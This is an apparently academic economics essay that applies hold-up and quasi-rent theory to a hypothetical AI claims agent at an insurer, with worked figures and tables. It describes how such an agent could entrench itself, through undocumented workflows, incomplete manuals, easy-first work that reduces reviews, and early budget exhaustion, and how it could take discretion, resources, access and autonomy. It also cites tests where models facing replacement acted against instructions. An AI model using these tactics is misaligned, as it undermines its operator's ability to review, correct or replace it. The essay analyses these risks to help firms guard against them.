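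| State of the claims agent (monthly figures) | Agent nets | Rival nets | Cost of moving | Replacing is worth | Appropriable quasi-rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly installed | $15,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Has learned the firm's claims | $16,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Has built undocumented workflows | $15,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Has built undocumented workflows that also slow the work | $14,500 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $6,500 |

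The quasi-rent grows when the agent learns the firm's claims, because the agent becomes more useful. It also grows when the agent builds undocumented workflows, but only because the insurer's alternative gets worse. The agent is worth the same as before, and the monthly accounts show $15,000 throughout. If the workflows also slow the work, the insurer loses $500 a month, which is the waste in Shleifer and Vishny's model, and the quasi-rent is still $1,500 higher than at the start.

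Klotz gives some support to the idea that missing documentation is expensive. He lists migrating old systems among coding agents' weak points, because those systems contain undocumented dependencies and business rules. An insurer that asked a new agent to untangle the old agent's programs would be giving it this kind of task. But coding agents may become good at this, in which case the cost of switching agents will fall, and the quasi-rent with it.

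An agent can become hard to replace without aiming to. If its reward counts closed claims, it gets no reward for writing a manual that a replacement could use, so it doesn't write one. Selection can have a similar effect across many firms. Firms replace the agents that are cheap to replace, so after a few years the remaining agents will tend to be expensive to remove, even if none of them did anything to bring this about.

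The insurer has the same $7,000 at stake in every case, but the likely outcome depends on why the workflows are undocumented. If nobody rewarded documentation, asking for a manual and checking it should largely fix the problem. An agent trying to keep its place, however, would have reason to leave the important parts out of the manual.

### Measured dependence

The best measurements of whether people lose a skill when they work with AI come from studies of doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). According to the review, they followed 19 experienced endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the software,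 in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

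*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial at three Norwegian clinics, which found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

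| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Six of the thirteen doctors had lower rates at the end, five had higher rates and two were unchanged. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a small one remains possible and the two teams counted different things.

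Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the study designs explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some of their patients when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss may fade once people go back to working alone. The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence about beginners, because they gained experience throughout, which could hide a loss, and some performed very few examinations in the last phase.

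If skills do come back, losing them adds a temporary cost to leaving the agent. Suppose the insurer's handlers have to cover the changeover to a new agent, and their rustiness costs the insurer $8,000 a month for three months. The cost of moving rises from $96,000 to $120,000, or $5,000 a month, and the monthly quasi-rent rises from $5,000 to $6,000. Claims handlers could lose more skill than the endoscopists in these clinics did. The endoscopists still carried out every examination themselves, whereas a claims agent may leave the handlers with no ordinary claims to practise on.

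A different kind of dependence appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT app. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Many of the protesters missed the older model's manner, although they had no databases to reconnect or staff to retrain. The episode shows that users can value a familiar system well above a newer one that its maker considers better. It doesn't show how much they would have paid to keep it, and most of them were individuals chatting with the model, not firms that had handed work to an agent.

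Figures for firms are scarcer. Klotz offers a conceptual analysis with no measurements of switching costs, and he considers AI-assisted development too new for large-scale empirical study. He cites a long-standing rule of thumb that running, maintaining and extending a software system takes 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost, and a finding that more than 62% of programs written by language models contained weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A firm whose agent writes a lot of code may therefore face high maintenance costs, but neither figure measures how much those costs rise when a different agent takes over the code.

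None of this evidence shows an AI agent trying to make itself hard to replace, as people did in Crozier's factories and in Shleifer and Vishny's examples. The colonoscopy software marks spots on a screen and has no control over how a clinic organises its work. GPT-4o's users became attached to it, but their protests don't show that it was trying to be kept.

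## What can an AI agent take if it is not paid?

The claims agent's conduct can cost the insurer up to $5,000 a month before replacing it would save money, but the agent can't raise its price because it isn't paid. Economists have studied people in a similar position, who run an organisation but can't take cash out of it.

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, examined regulated monopolies such as gas and electricity companies. If such a company earns too much, the regulator makes it lower its prices, so the owners gain little when costs fall. The managers can spend the surplus inside the company on thick rugs, large expense accounts, shorter hours and agreeable colleagues. Alchian and Kessel think these managers are no greedier than other people. Managers everywhere want both money and comfort, but under regulation they give up less money by choosing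 comfort. They add that many people control resources they don't own, such as an administrator who assigns offices and jobs.

An AI agent may control much of what the firm owns, but it cannot take money. It could instead take discretion, resources, access or autonomy.

### Discretion

Discretion is latitude over how to do the work. Oliver Williamson's doctoral dissertation, published in 1964, was about the discretion of company managers. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he recalls assuming that managers often had effective control of their firms and pursued their own satisfaction, of which the firm's profit was only one part. Williamson (1972), in *Managerial Discretion Models*, uses the term *expense preference* to describe liking certain kinds of spending for their own sake. Machlup, in *Theories of the Firm*, describes two such kinds, spending on staff and spending on managers' own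 perks.

A simplified version shows how the preference costs the owners money. Suppose spending S on staff brings in revenue R(S), with diminishing returns, and the manager gets extra satisfaction worth v from each dollar spent on staff. He chooses S to maximize R(S) − S + vS, so he keeps hiring until the last dollar brings in only 1 − v dollars. If v is 0.3, the last dollar brings in 70 cents, and the owners lose 30 cents on it. A manager without the preference would stop hiring when the last dollar brought in exactly one dollar.

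The manager can do this only within limits. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains that shareholders and the financial market require a minimum profit, and that managers who fail to deliver it risk losing their jobs. The insurer's $5,000 margin limits the claims agent in a similar way.

The preference also affects more than overheads. Baker considers Williamson's model more radical than one in which managers maximise profit and then divert some of it, because Williamson's managers let their preferences influence the firm's prices and output. An AI agent's discretion could work in the same way. Suppose the claims agent tends to close claims quickly. When its instructions leave it free to ask for a photograph of the damage, it doesn't ask, so it slightly overpays some claims. This loss is in the settlements, so no one will find it by looking for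 lavish spending.

To estimate the loss, the insurer can ask experienced handlers to rework a random sample of closed files. Suppose they rework 500 and find that the agent overpaid 30 of them by an average of $20. The loss is $600, or $1.20 a file, which comes to $1,200 a month at 1,000 claims a month. If a few very large settlements account for most of the loss, a sample of 500 could easily miss them.

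Watching the agent more closely might not reveal much. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why a language-model agent has information its supervisor lacks. The agent works from a limited window of text the supervisor has not seen, its behavior is hard to explain from its internal parameters, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all.

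Williamson later played down managerial discretion because he came to think that large companies had checked it by splitting into semi-autonomous divisions, under a head office that monitored their results and moved cash to the best uses. A firm with several agents doing similar work may be able to check them in the same way. But an insurer with one claims agent has nothing to compare it with unless it pays to run a second.

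### Resources

The resources an AI agent could take are computing capacity, budget and staff time. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers have reasons to expand a firm beyond its best size, because growth increases the resources they control and therefore their power. Paying cash out to shareholders reduces that power. This conflict between managers and shareholders is sharpest when a firm has a lot of *free cash flow*, the cash left over after it has funded every project that is worth its cost. Competition usually punishes waste, but Jensen notes that it is often weaker in activities that earn quasi-rents, which also generate a lot of free cash flow, so his argument implies that a firm should expect the most waste in those activities.

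Jensen's main evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which gave the companies a great deal of cash, and when consumption fell they had too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration, and some bought companies in other industries, with Mobil going into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. Jensen cites a study of 30 large oil firms in 1982–84, which estimated that what the industry found was worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar it spent on exploration and development.

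Jensen also cites a finding that oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration and rise when they announced less, while investment announcements by other industrial firms had the opposite effect. This suggests that investors thought the exploration spending was wasteful. It doesn't show that managers wanted power, since they may have misjudged the price of oil, and Jensen blames bad luck for part of the oil companies' losses in other industries.

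A claims agent with a generous computing budget might reread every open file each night, or refer questions to staff that it could have settled itself. The insurer can calculate the loss using Jensen's cents on the dollar, counting only the part of the spending that brings nothing back. If the agent spends an extra $3,000 a month on computing and this saves the insurer $2,100 in better settlements, the return is 70 cents on the dollar and the cost is $900. The spending is easy to find, since somebody has to pay for the computing. To measure the return, the insurer would have to turn off the extra work for some claims and compare the results. Even then it might miss part of the return, because some spending adds to what the firm can do later and not to current output, a distinction Machlup makes when he classifies a firm's expenses.

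### Access

Access is permission to use systems, data and credentials such as passwords. In 1998 the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that access can give power to people who own nothing, whereas Grossman and Hart had traced power to the ownership of assets. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales ask where power comes from in a firm that has no unique assets to own.

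They give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, whose institutional investors disliked its direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and several key executives and important clients went with him. The investors owned the company, but the clients and executives had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

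*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by Rajan and Zingales, starts from a *critical resource*, which can be a machine, an idea, a list of clients or a talented person. When a firm lets someone work with the resource, she gains no new right to decide anything, but she can learn to use it well and become worth more to the firm than someone who has not learned. The firm would lose that difference if she stopped work, so she can claim a share of it. Rajan and Zingales argue that regulating access can encourage specific investment better than ownership does, because a person with access gains power only if she makes the right investment, while an owner can withhold his asset whether or not he has learned anything. They also argue that ownership can weaken the incentive to specialise.

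The claims agent might have access to the policy database, the payment system and the mailbox that garages write to. Working with these systems makes it harder to replace, but it can't take clients with it as Maurice Saatchi did. The insurer can also cancel its password in a minute, whereas Saatchi's shareholders couldn't end his friendships with clients. But cancelling the password stops all the work that depends on it, and doesn't recover any data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

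In Rajan and Zingales's theory, the power that comes with access is also an incentive to learn. An AI agent that learns from its work anyway doesn't need this incentive, so encouraging it to learn is no reason for the insurer to give it more access than the work requires.

A permission may cost nothing if the agent never misuses it, so the insurer has to estimate an expected loss. If the payment password creates a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost $480,000, the expected loss is $9,600 a year, or $800 a month. The insurer could also ask what another company would charge to cover the risk. Either way, the estimate is uncertain because few firms have used such agents long enough to know how often things go wrong.

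### Autonomy

Autonomy is freedom from review, interruption or replacement. It differs from discretion, because an agent could choose among many settlements while a person reviews each one, or among only a few with no review.

The closest precedent is a 1935 remark by the economist John Hicks, which Alchian and Kessel quote: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Hicks reasoned that profit often changes little when output is somewhat above or below the most profitable level, so a monopolist who finds constant adjustment tiresome loses very little profit by not adjusting output. Alchian and Kessel's list of comforts includes administrative procedures that spare executives wear and tear at the company's expense.

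An AI agent doesn't tire, but it would still gain from a quiet life because reviews and interruptions can delay or prevent the outcome it works towards. If the claims agent's conduct tends towards closing claims, it closes none while it waits for a reviewer. It might process the simplest claims first, so that reviewers find nothing wrong for months and the insurer decides to review less often.

Mistakes last longer when reviews are less frequent. Suppose the insurer goes from a review every ten days to one every thirty. A fault that starts on a random day now lasts an average of fifteen days before the next review, up from five. If a fault costs $1,200 a day and a new one starts about every eight months, the ten extra days cost $12,000 per fault, or $1,500 a month. The insurer saves $400 a month in reviewers' time, so the agent's added autonomy costs it a net $1,100 a month.

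| What the agent gains | How the insurer can estimate the cost | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Rework a random sample of closed files | $1,200 |
| Resources | Extra spending, less what it brings back | $900 |
| Access | Chance of misuse times the damage | $800 |
| Autonomy | Extra days before anyone finds a fault, less reviewers' time saved | $1,100 |
| Total | | $4,000 |

The total is below $5,000, so the insurer is still better off keeping the agent. Some of the losses may overlap, since an agent that nobody reviews can also overpay for longer. If they do, the true total is smaller.

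### Why an agent with almost any goal might gain

A manager wants a large staff or a comfortable office because he is human, and an AI agent has no obvious reason to want either. But researchers on AI risk argue that some means are useful for nearly every end, which they call *instrumental convergence*. Rauba and colleagues cite the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković for the claim that such intermediate goals can arise whatever the final goal is.

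Suppose, for example, that an agent can bring about any of four outcomes, and wider access would add twelve more. Its goal ranks all sixteen from best to worst. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is one of the new outcomes, in which case it gains from the access. Otherwise it can ignore the new options and is no worse off, so no ranking gives it a reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies to computing capacity and discretion, which also add options, and to autonomy, because a reviewer can take options away.

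The calculation depends on several assumptions that may not hold for present systems. Developers train AI agents towards particular goals, so the rankings are not equally likely. If training has taught an agent to prefer doing the job with the tools it already has, the agent ranks outcomes partly by how it reached them and has a reason to refuse wider access. The calculation also ignores the time that obtaining access may take and the scrutiny it may attract.

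An agent also has no use for a larger budget next month if its goal ends with the current claim. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, observe that people will switch some AI systems off after each run, which limits what those systems can carry forward. A claims agent that keeps notes from month to month is less limited.

Rauba and colleagues say the argument was speculative until recently, but they now cite simulations in which language models learned that they faced imminent replacement and acted against their instructions. These results show that some models can behave this way when a test presents a threat. They are weaker evidence about how an agent would behave during routine work. The calculation above doesn't settle that either, because it shows only which agents would gain, not which ones would act on it.

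Machlup complained that economists could list so many things a manager might enjoy, from prestige to theatre tickets, that a model containing all of them predicted nothing. He preferred simple models like Williamson's, which add one or two named preferences to the profit motive. Claims about what an AI agent might take should be limited in the same way. An agent that tends towards closing claims has a use for fewer evidence checks and reviews, but not for the marketing department's customer data. If it started collecting that data, that explanation of its conduct would be wrong or incomplete.

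### How taking in kind differs from a price rise

When the publisher cut the rate he paid for the printing press, he gained exactly what the press owner lost, but someone who takes a benefit in kind may gain less than the other party loses. Alchian and Kessel point out that a dollar is worth less to a person who can spend it only in restricted ways. A manager might put a $1,000 rug in his office that he would have paid $400 for at home, so the company loses $1,000 and he gains the equivalent of $400. Likewise, the claims agent may save a few seconds by not asking for a photograph, while the insurer overpays by $20.

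An agent can also gain much more than the insurer loses. Permission to read ten years of closed claims, for example, might greatly help the agent towards its goal while causing the insurer almost no loss. An insurer therefore can't use its own loss to estimate how much an agent gains.

The insurer may lose money even if the agent gains nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term *influence costs* for the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. These costs include what the organisation spends on controlling this behaviour. For the insurer, that would mean the wages of the people who rework sample files and review the agent's decisions, even in months when they find nothing.

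The costs in the table are harder for the insurer to notice than a price rise, which shows up on an invoice. Only the spending on resources has its own entry in the accounts, and that entry doesn't separate useful computing from the rest. The overpayments appear as claims paid, and the risk from the password doesn't appear anywhere until something goes wrong. If the agent behaved this way from the day the insurer installed it, the insurer wouldn't see its monthly gain fall, because it would have no better month to compare with.

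A company can undo a price rise by correcting one invoice. Cutting a computing budget may be nearly as quick, but restoring regular reviews is slow if the reviewers have moved to other jobs. Staff whose jobs had come to depend on the agent's extra work would also have reason to object to cutting it. Jensen observed that cancelling projects threatens the careers of those who work on them, so companies often don't make the cuts until a crisis forces them to.

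Taking in kind can also increase what is left to take. Rajan and Zingales note that the way a firm allocates power today affects who will have power later. If a supplier raises its price by $800 a month, the insurer's margin over replacing it falls from $5,000 to $4,200, which leaves the supplier less to take. Now suppose the claims agent gets the payment password, which also costs the insurer $800 a month in expected losses. The garages and the accounts staff build their routines around the agent's payments, so moving to a new agent becomes $12,000 more expensive, or $500 a month over 24 months. The margin is now $5,000 plus $500 less $800, or $4,700. If moving became $24,000 more expensive, the margin would rise to $5,200, and the agent could take more than it could before it had the password.

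### Is it still a rent?

People usually think of a rent as income, but the claims agent has none. Whatever it earns belongs to the insurer.

Carlier and Davidson discuss *agency rents*, which an agent can get because its aims differ from the principal's and the principal can't monitor it perfectly. Economists' models of agency usually assume that the agent works for pay. AI systems will probably work because that is their default behaviour, but Carlier and Davidson don't think this changes the models much, since some other resource that the system cares about can replace the wage. An AI system needs computing power to run, so its rent would be any extra computing power it can use for its own purposes.

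This suggestion works well in one respect. Economists usually measure an agent's rent as what it gets above the least it would accept to do the job. An AI agent that works by default would do the job for nothing, so everything it diverts to its own purposes counts as rent. But the claims agent earns no rent when it rereads the insurer's files for the insurer's benefit, even if this wastes money. The agent must also be able to keep or use what it gets. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI system might do so by, for example, saving money, influencing people or buying hardware. They say that researchers still need to clarify what it would mean for a system to accumulate rents.

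In other respects computing power is a poor substitute for a wage. Unlike wages, which a worker can spend on anything, it is useful only for computing, so it resembles the manager's restricted dollar. Firms also set wages to get people to work harder, and many results in agency theory follow from that choice. Nobody offers the claims agent extra computing power to make it try harder. Carlier and Davidson warn that the models are brittle and that there is no general answer to how large an AI agent's rents would be.

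Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on Carlier and Davidson's essay, questioned whether imperfect monitoring is enough to create a rent. If many similar agents compete for a job, they should bid away anything they could gain by shirking, and any remaining rent looks more like a monopolist's. Carlier and Davidson had originally claimed that agents would inevitably get some agency rents, but they softened this to say that agents could get them.

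In the insurer's case, by contrast, switching costs create the opportunity to take value, and poor monitoring makes it easier for the agent to do so. The insurer would keep the whole $5,000 if it could see everything the agent did and correct whatever it disliked.

That $5,000 depends on what the insurer would lose by switching, not on whether the agent has an income, so the term "rent" applies to the insurer's loss. It applies to the agent's gain only if the agent's conduct is directed at some outcome that the extra discretion, resources, access or autonomy would serve. Otherwise the insurer has lost money that nobody has taken.

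The insurer could try to tell these cases apart using Alchian and Kessel's basic principle that people use more of something when they have to give up less to get it. It could make the agent give up more for its nightly rereading of files, for instance by letting the rereading delay the closing of claims. A fault in the software would probably cause the same amount of rereading as before. If the agent reread fewer files as the delay grew, it would be trading one thing against another, which is evidence that its conduct is directed at something. The insurer would still have to find out whether that was what it wanted.

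## Can hold-up happen without any renegotiation?

In most economic models of hold-up, one side asks for new terms. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) describes how a buyer and a seller typically invest under an incomplete contract and renegotiate it once they know more. The claims agent has signed no contract and never asks for new terms, so it isn't obvious that its conduct can count as hold-up.

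Renegotiation may be less essential to hold-up than these models suggest. According to *The holdup game* (2020), a chapter on the Fisher Body dispute, the holdup problem generally means that a party invests too little because it expects not to capture the full return. A firm can expect this without expecting the other side to demand new terms. The other side might act first on matters the contract doesn't cover, or do the job less well. The firm might also concede before anyone asks, or notice a loss and put up with it.

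### Acting first

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries "watch and interpret each other's behavior". Schelling studied how one side can settle the outcome by limiting its own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If both sides can bind themselves in this way, the first to do so wins.

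An act can have the same effect as a bet. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up until he can't stop, which forces the other driver to yield. In another, one side takes a position that the other can end only by an overt act that harms both.

Suppose the claims agent's instructions don't specify which assessors should inspect water damage, and the agent sends all these claims to one firm, which replies quickly and rarely disputes an amount. Within three months, the insurer's other assessors have found other customers. The agent never asked the insurer to agree to this arrangement. The insurer can change it at any time, but hundreds of claims would now have to wait while it looked for new assessors.

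Unlike the driver, the agent can stop as soon as someone tells it to. Schelling notes that a party who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, because nobody can deter him from his position. An AI agent can receive messages at any hour, so it lacks this advantage. The insurer's difficulty comes from what changed around the agent in those three months.

A party can also use the existing terms against the other side, without making a new demand. The blog post *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) quotes Benjamin Klein's argument that written terms are always imperfect, so a party can hold up the other by enforcing them rigidly, even against their intent. An agent instructed to close every claim within five days might close claims on the fifth day even if they still lack evidence. But the insurer, unlike a party to a contract, can rewrite the instruction on its own.

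### Lowering quality

Klein and colleagues describe an owner's neglect of a rented machine as an unexpected rise in the effective rental price, because the user gets less for the same rent. An owner can do similar damage by inventing breakdowns, and the user would find the deception hard to prove in court.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model this kind of loss in *The Proper Scope of Government*. They ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. The prison's manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), for instance because the prison hires cheaper guards. The contract is vague enough that the cut doesn't breach it. Both sides can see the fall in quality, but neither can prove it to a court, and the government has no other prison to use.

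The effort e that is best for both sides together maximizes c(e) − b(e) − e, where c(e) is the saving and b(e) is the fall in quality. A contractor who controls the prison keeps the savings and needs nobody's approval to make them, so he ignores quality and maximizes c(e) − e. In an invented example, measured in thousands of dollars, the saving is 20√e and the fall in quality is e.

| Effort spent on cutting costs | Saving | Fall in quality | Contractor's gain | Combined gain |
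|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The contractor chooses 100, although 25 would be better overall. Once he has found the savings, reversing them would restore 100 in quality but lose 200 in savings, so the two sides have nothing to renegotiate. In the model, they bargain only over quality improvements, because the contractor won't make those unless the government agrees to pay.

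A government employee who runs the prison needs approval for any change because the government owns the prison. The insurer owns its claims agent, so the agent is formally in the employee's position. But an agent with real authority over how it handles claims may change its methods without asking, as the contractor does. The protection that Hart and colleagues expect from ownership therefore depends on whether the agent's changes actually go to the insurer for approval.

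They also mention critics who fear that private schools would find ways to turn away children who are expensive to teach, without violating the letter of their contracts. The claims agent could do something similar by referring every awkward claim to the insurer's eight remaining staff. This would improve its own record but give the staff more work.

Hart and Moore distinguish performance within the letter of a contract from performance within its spirit. A court can tell whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good. In their model, a party who feels shortchanged does only what the letter requires, which they call *shading*. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, the seller can supply it at no cost, and they have not agreed on a price in advance. The buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. If each shades by 20 cents for every dollar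 of grievance, the buyer shades by 12 and the seller by 8 at a price of 60, while at a price of 30 the buyer shades by 6 and the seller by 14. The total loss is 20 at any price, because paying the seller more only moves the grievance to the buyer. A promise not to shade is worthless because no court can enforce it. Fixing the price in advance can remove the loss, but bargaining after the event can't.

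Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in a follow-up also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this in an experiment. People shaded significantly under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. No comparable evidence shows that an AI agent feels shortchanged, so the motive in this model is a poor guide to the claims agent. The model is still relevant because it shows that a party can openly withhold performance, and that renegotiation can't always restore it.

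### Conceding before anyone asks

In Schelling's account, one side concedes because it expects the other not to, and it may never test that belief. He takes the term *coercive deficiency* from Arthur Smithies, who used it to describe a government agency deliberately spending its annual allowance so early in the year that its need for more money becomes irresistibly urgent.

A claims agent that rereads files every night might use up its monthly computing budget by the 20th. Claims would then stop for ten days, so the insurer adds $3,000. After this happens three times, the claims manager raises the budget at the start of each month to avoid the interruption. The insurer still loses $900 a month on this spending, but the records now contain no shortage or request, only the manager's decision to spend more.

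A premium that a buyer pays to keep a supplier honest is also a concession made in advance. Klein and colleagues explain that the premium must be larger when cheating would bring the supplier a larger immediate gain, and that this gain grows with the time it takes to detect a violation or switch suppliers. The buyer pays because the supplier could hold him up, even if the supplier never makes a demand.

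### Putting up with it

The owner of the printing press accepted $3,600 a day from publisher B because his best alternative would have left him $100 worse off. B's announcement of the lower rate did not affect this comparison, so the owner would also have kept printing if B had started paying $3,600 without announcing it.

Taking a little at a time can make a loss even easier to put up with. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) considers someone whose adversary can retaliate "only in the large economy size". By acting in small steps, that person may never cause an event dramatic enough to trigger a response. Suppose the claims agent's conduct costs the insurer $500 in the first month, and the monthly loss grows by $500 each month after that. A manager who compares each month with the one before never sees a change worth replacing the agent over. By the twelfth month, the loss is $6,000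 a month, which is $1,000 more than the monthly cost of switching. An insurer that compared the full monthly loss with the cost of switching would see that switching saves money after the tenth month, when the loss reached $5,000.

### The keep-or-replace game

None of these authors applies the argument to an asset that has goals of its own. A simple game does so, using Schelling's first mover and Klein and colleagues' comparison between staying and leaving. It has three stages:

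1. The insurer decides whether to install the claims agent, which costs the equivalent of $4,000 a month and which it can't recover.
2. The agent takes an amount t each month, as discretion, resources, access or autonomy. The insurer sees t.
3. The insurer keeps the agent or replaces it.

The solution starts from the last stage, in which the insurer keeps or replaces the agent. Let V be what the agent nets the insurer before any taking, t the amount the agent takes, W what the best rival would net, and F the monthly cost of moving to the rival. The insurer keeps the agent if V − t is at least W − F, so t can be at most V − W + F. With V = $15,000, W = $14,000 and F = $4,000, this limit is $5,000, equal to the appropriable quasi-rent. This limit is the *replacement threshold*, the most the agent can take without being replaced.

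At the second stage, an agent that gains from each extra dollar of taking, and gains nothing once the insurer has replaced it, takes exactly $5,000. The insurer sees this and keeps it, because it would have $10,000 a month either way. (If a tie makes the insurer switch, the agent takes a dollar less.)

Now suppose the agent demands $5,000 a month in kind from the insurer and refuses to work otherwise. The insurer accepts any demand up to $5,000 and replaces the agent if it asks for more, so the agent's best demand is also $5,000. The division is the same because the insurer compares what it would have after keeping the agent with what it would have after replacing it, and neither amount depends on whether anyone made a demand.

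Silent taking can cost the insurer more than open bargaining. Hart and colleagues assume that parties who renegotiate split the gains equally, which would give the agent $2,500 here. By taking first, the agent gets what it would get from a take-it-or-leave-it offer, without having to make such an offer credible.

### Whether the insurer installs the agent

At the first stage, the insurer compares installing the agent with handling claims without AI, which would net $4,500 a month. If it expects to lose $5,000, it will keep $6,000 ($15,000 − $4,000 − $5,000), so it installs the agent. If it expects undocumented workflows to raise the threshold to $7,000, it will keep only $4,000 and won't install the agent.

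| Expected outcome | Threshold of $5,000 | Threshold of $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes nothing | Keeps $11,000, installs | Keeps $11,000, installs |
| Open bargaining with an equal split | Keeps $8,500, installs | Keeps $7,500, installs |
| Open ultimatum, or taking without a demand | Keeps $6,000, installs | Keeps $4,000, does not install |

When the insurer doesn't install the agent, it gives up $6,500 a month that the agent would have added. This is the underinvestment described in the standard theory, and it happens even though nobody has demanded or taken anything. The agent gains nothing either. If the agent could guarantee that it would take no more than $6,000, the insurer would keep $5,000, enough to go ahead. But the insurer knows that once it has paid for the installation, an agent that wants more has no reason to stop at $6,000.

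These figures assume the rival would take nothing, although another AI agent might take some too. They also assume the insurer foresees the taking. An insurer that expects to lose nothing installs the agent in every case and discovers the loss later. Klein and colleagues use "opportunism" only for breaches the other side did not anticipate. By that definition, the insurer that expected to lose $5,000 has suffered no opportunism and has in effect paid a high price. It has still lost the money, and a threshold $2,000 higher would still have stopped the investment.

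### When the assumptions fail

*The insurer sees only part of what the agent takes.* Suppose it sees four-fifths and overlooks the rest, such as the risk that comes with a payment password. It tolerates a visible loss of up to $5,000, so the agent can take $6,250. An insurer that knew how much it was missing would switch agents when the visible loss passed $4,000, and the agent could again take at most $5,000. An insurer that overestimated the missing part might replace an agent worth keeping.

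*The agent does not know the threshold.* The agent may know little about what a rival offers or what a new installation would cost. Suppose it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be $3,000, $5,000 or $7,000, and that each dollar the insurer loses is worth the same to it.

| Monthly taking | Chance that the insurer keeps the agent | Average taking |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 3 in 3 | $3,000 |
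| $5,000 | 2 in 3 | $3,333 |
| $7,000 | 1 in 3 | $2,333 |

The agent still takes $5,000, but there is now a one in three chance that the insurer replaces it. When both sides know the threshold, the insurer never replaces the agent, and the taking only moves value between them. Uncertainty about the threshold adds the risk of paying for a new installation. Klein and colleagues similarly conclude that a supplier cheats when it expects to gain more from cheating than the buyer estimates, because the buyer then pays too small a premium to prevent it. An agent that cared more about staying in place would take $3,000 and avoid the risk.

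*The insurer does not choose the cheaper option.* Hart and Moore cite experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. People often refuse a proposal they consider greedy, although refusing costs them money. A claims manager might therefore replace the agent over a loss of $3,000, even if replacing it costs more. An agent that takes money without making a demand may provoke less anger than one that issues an ultimatum, because the manager has no greedy proposal to refuse, but these experiments don't test that.

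*The insurer can bind itself.* If the insurer could commit to replacing any agent that took more than $1,000, an agent that knew this would take $1,000. But if the agent took $2,000 anyway, the insurer would have $13,000 a month by keeping it and $10,000 by replacing it, so it would rather not carry out the threat. Schelling thinks such threats work only if the person making them can change his own incentives, for example by staking his reputation on them or signing a contract with a third party.

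*The relationship has an end date.* Klein and colleagues observe that a supplier who expects to lose the business has no reason to behave in the final period, however high his premium. An agent that knows it has a month left also has little to lose. Even an agent with no end date could take more than $5,000 a month once the insurer has decided to switch, if the insurer needs three months to connect a replacement, and could do so for all three months.

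*The insurer has sanctions short of replacement.* This weakens the result more than anything else, because an owner can usually do many things to an AI agent besides replacing it. Schelling thinks a threat to end foreign aid altogether may not be credible, because carrying it out would hurt both sides, but a threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse is credible. The insurer can likewise respond to each kind of taking separately. Suppose it could cap the computing budget at almost no cost, restore regular reviews for $400 a month, have a person approve payments for $1,000 and check every settlement for missing evidence for $1,500. It would stop any kind of taking that cost it more than the measure against it. The agent could then take at most $2,900 in all, well below the threshold.

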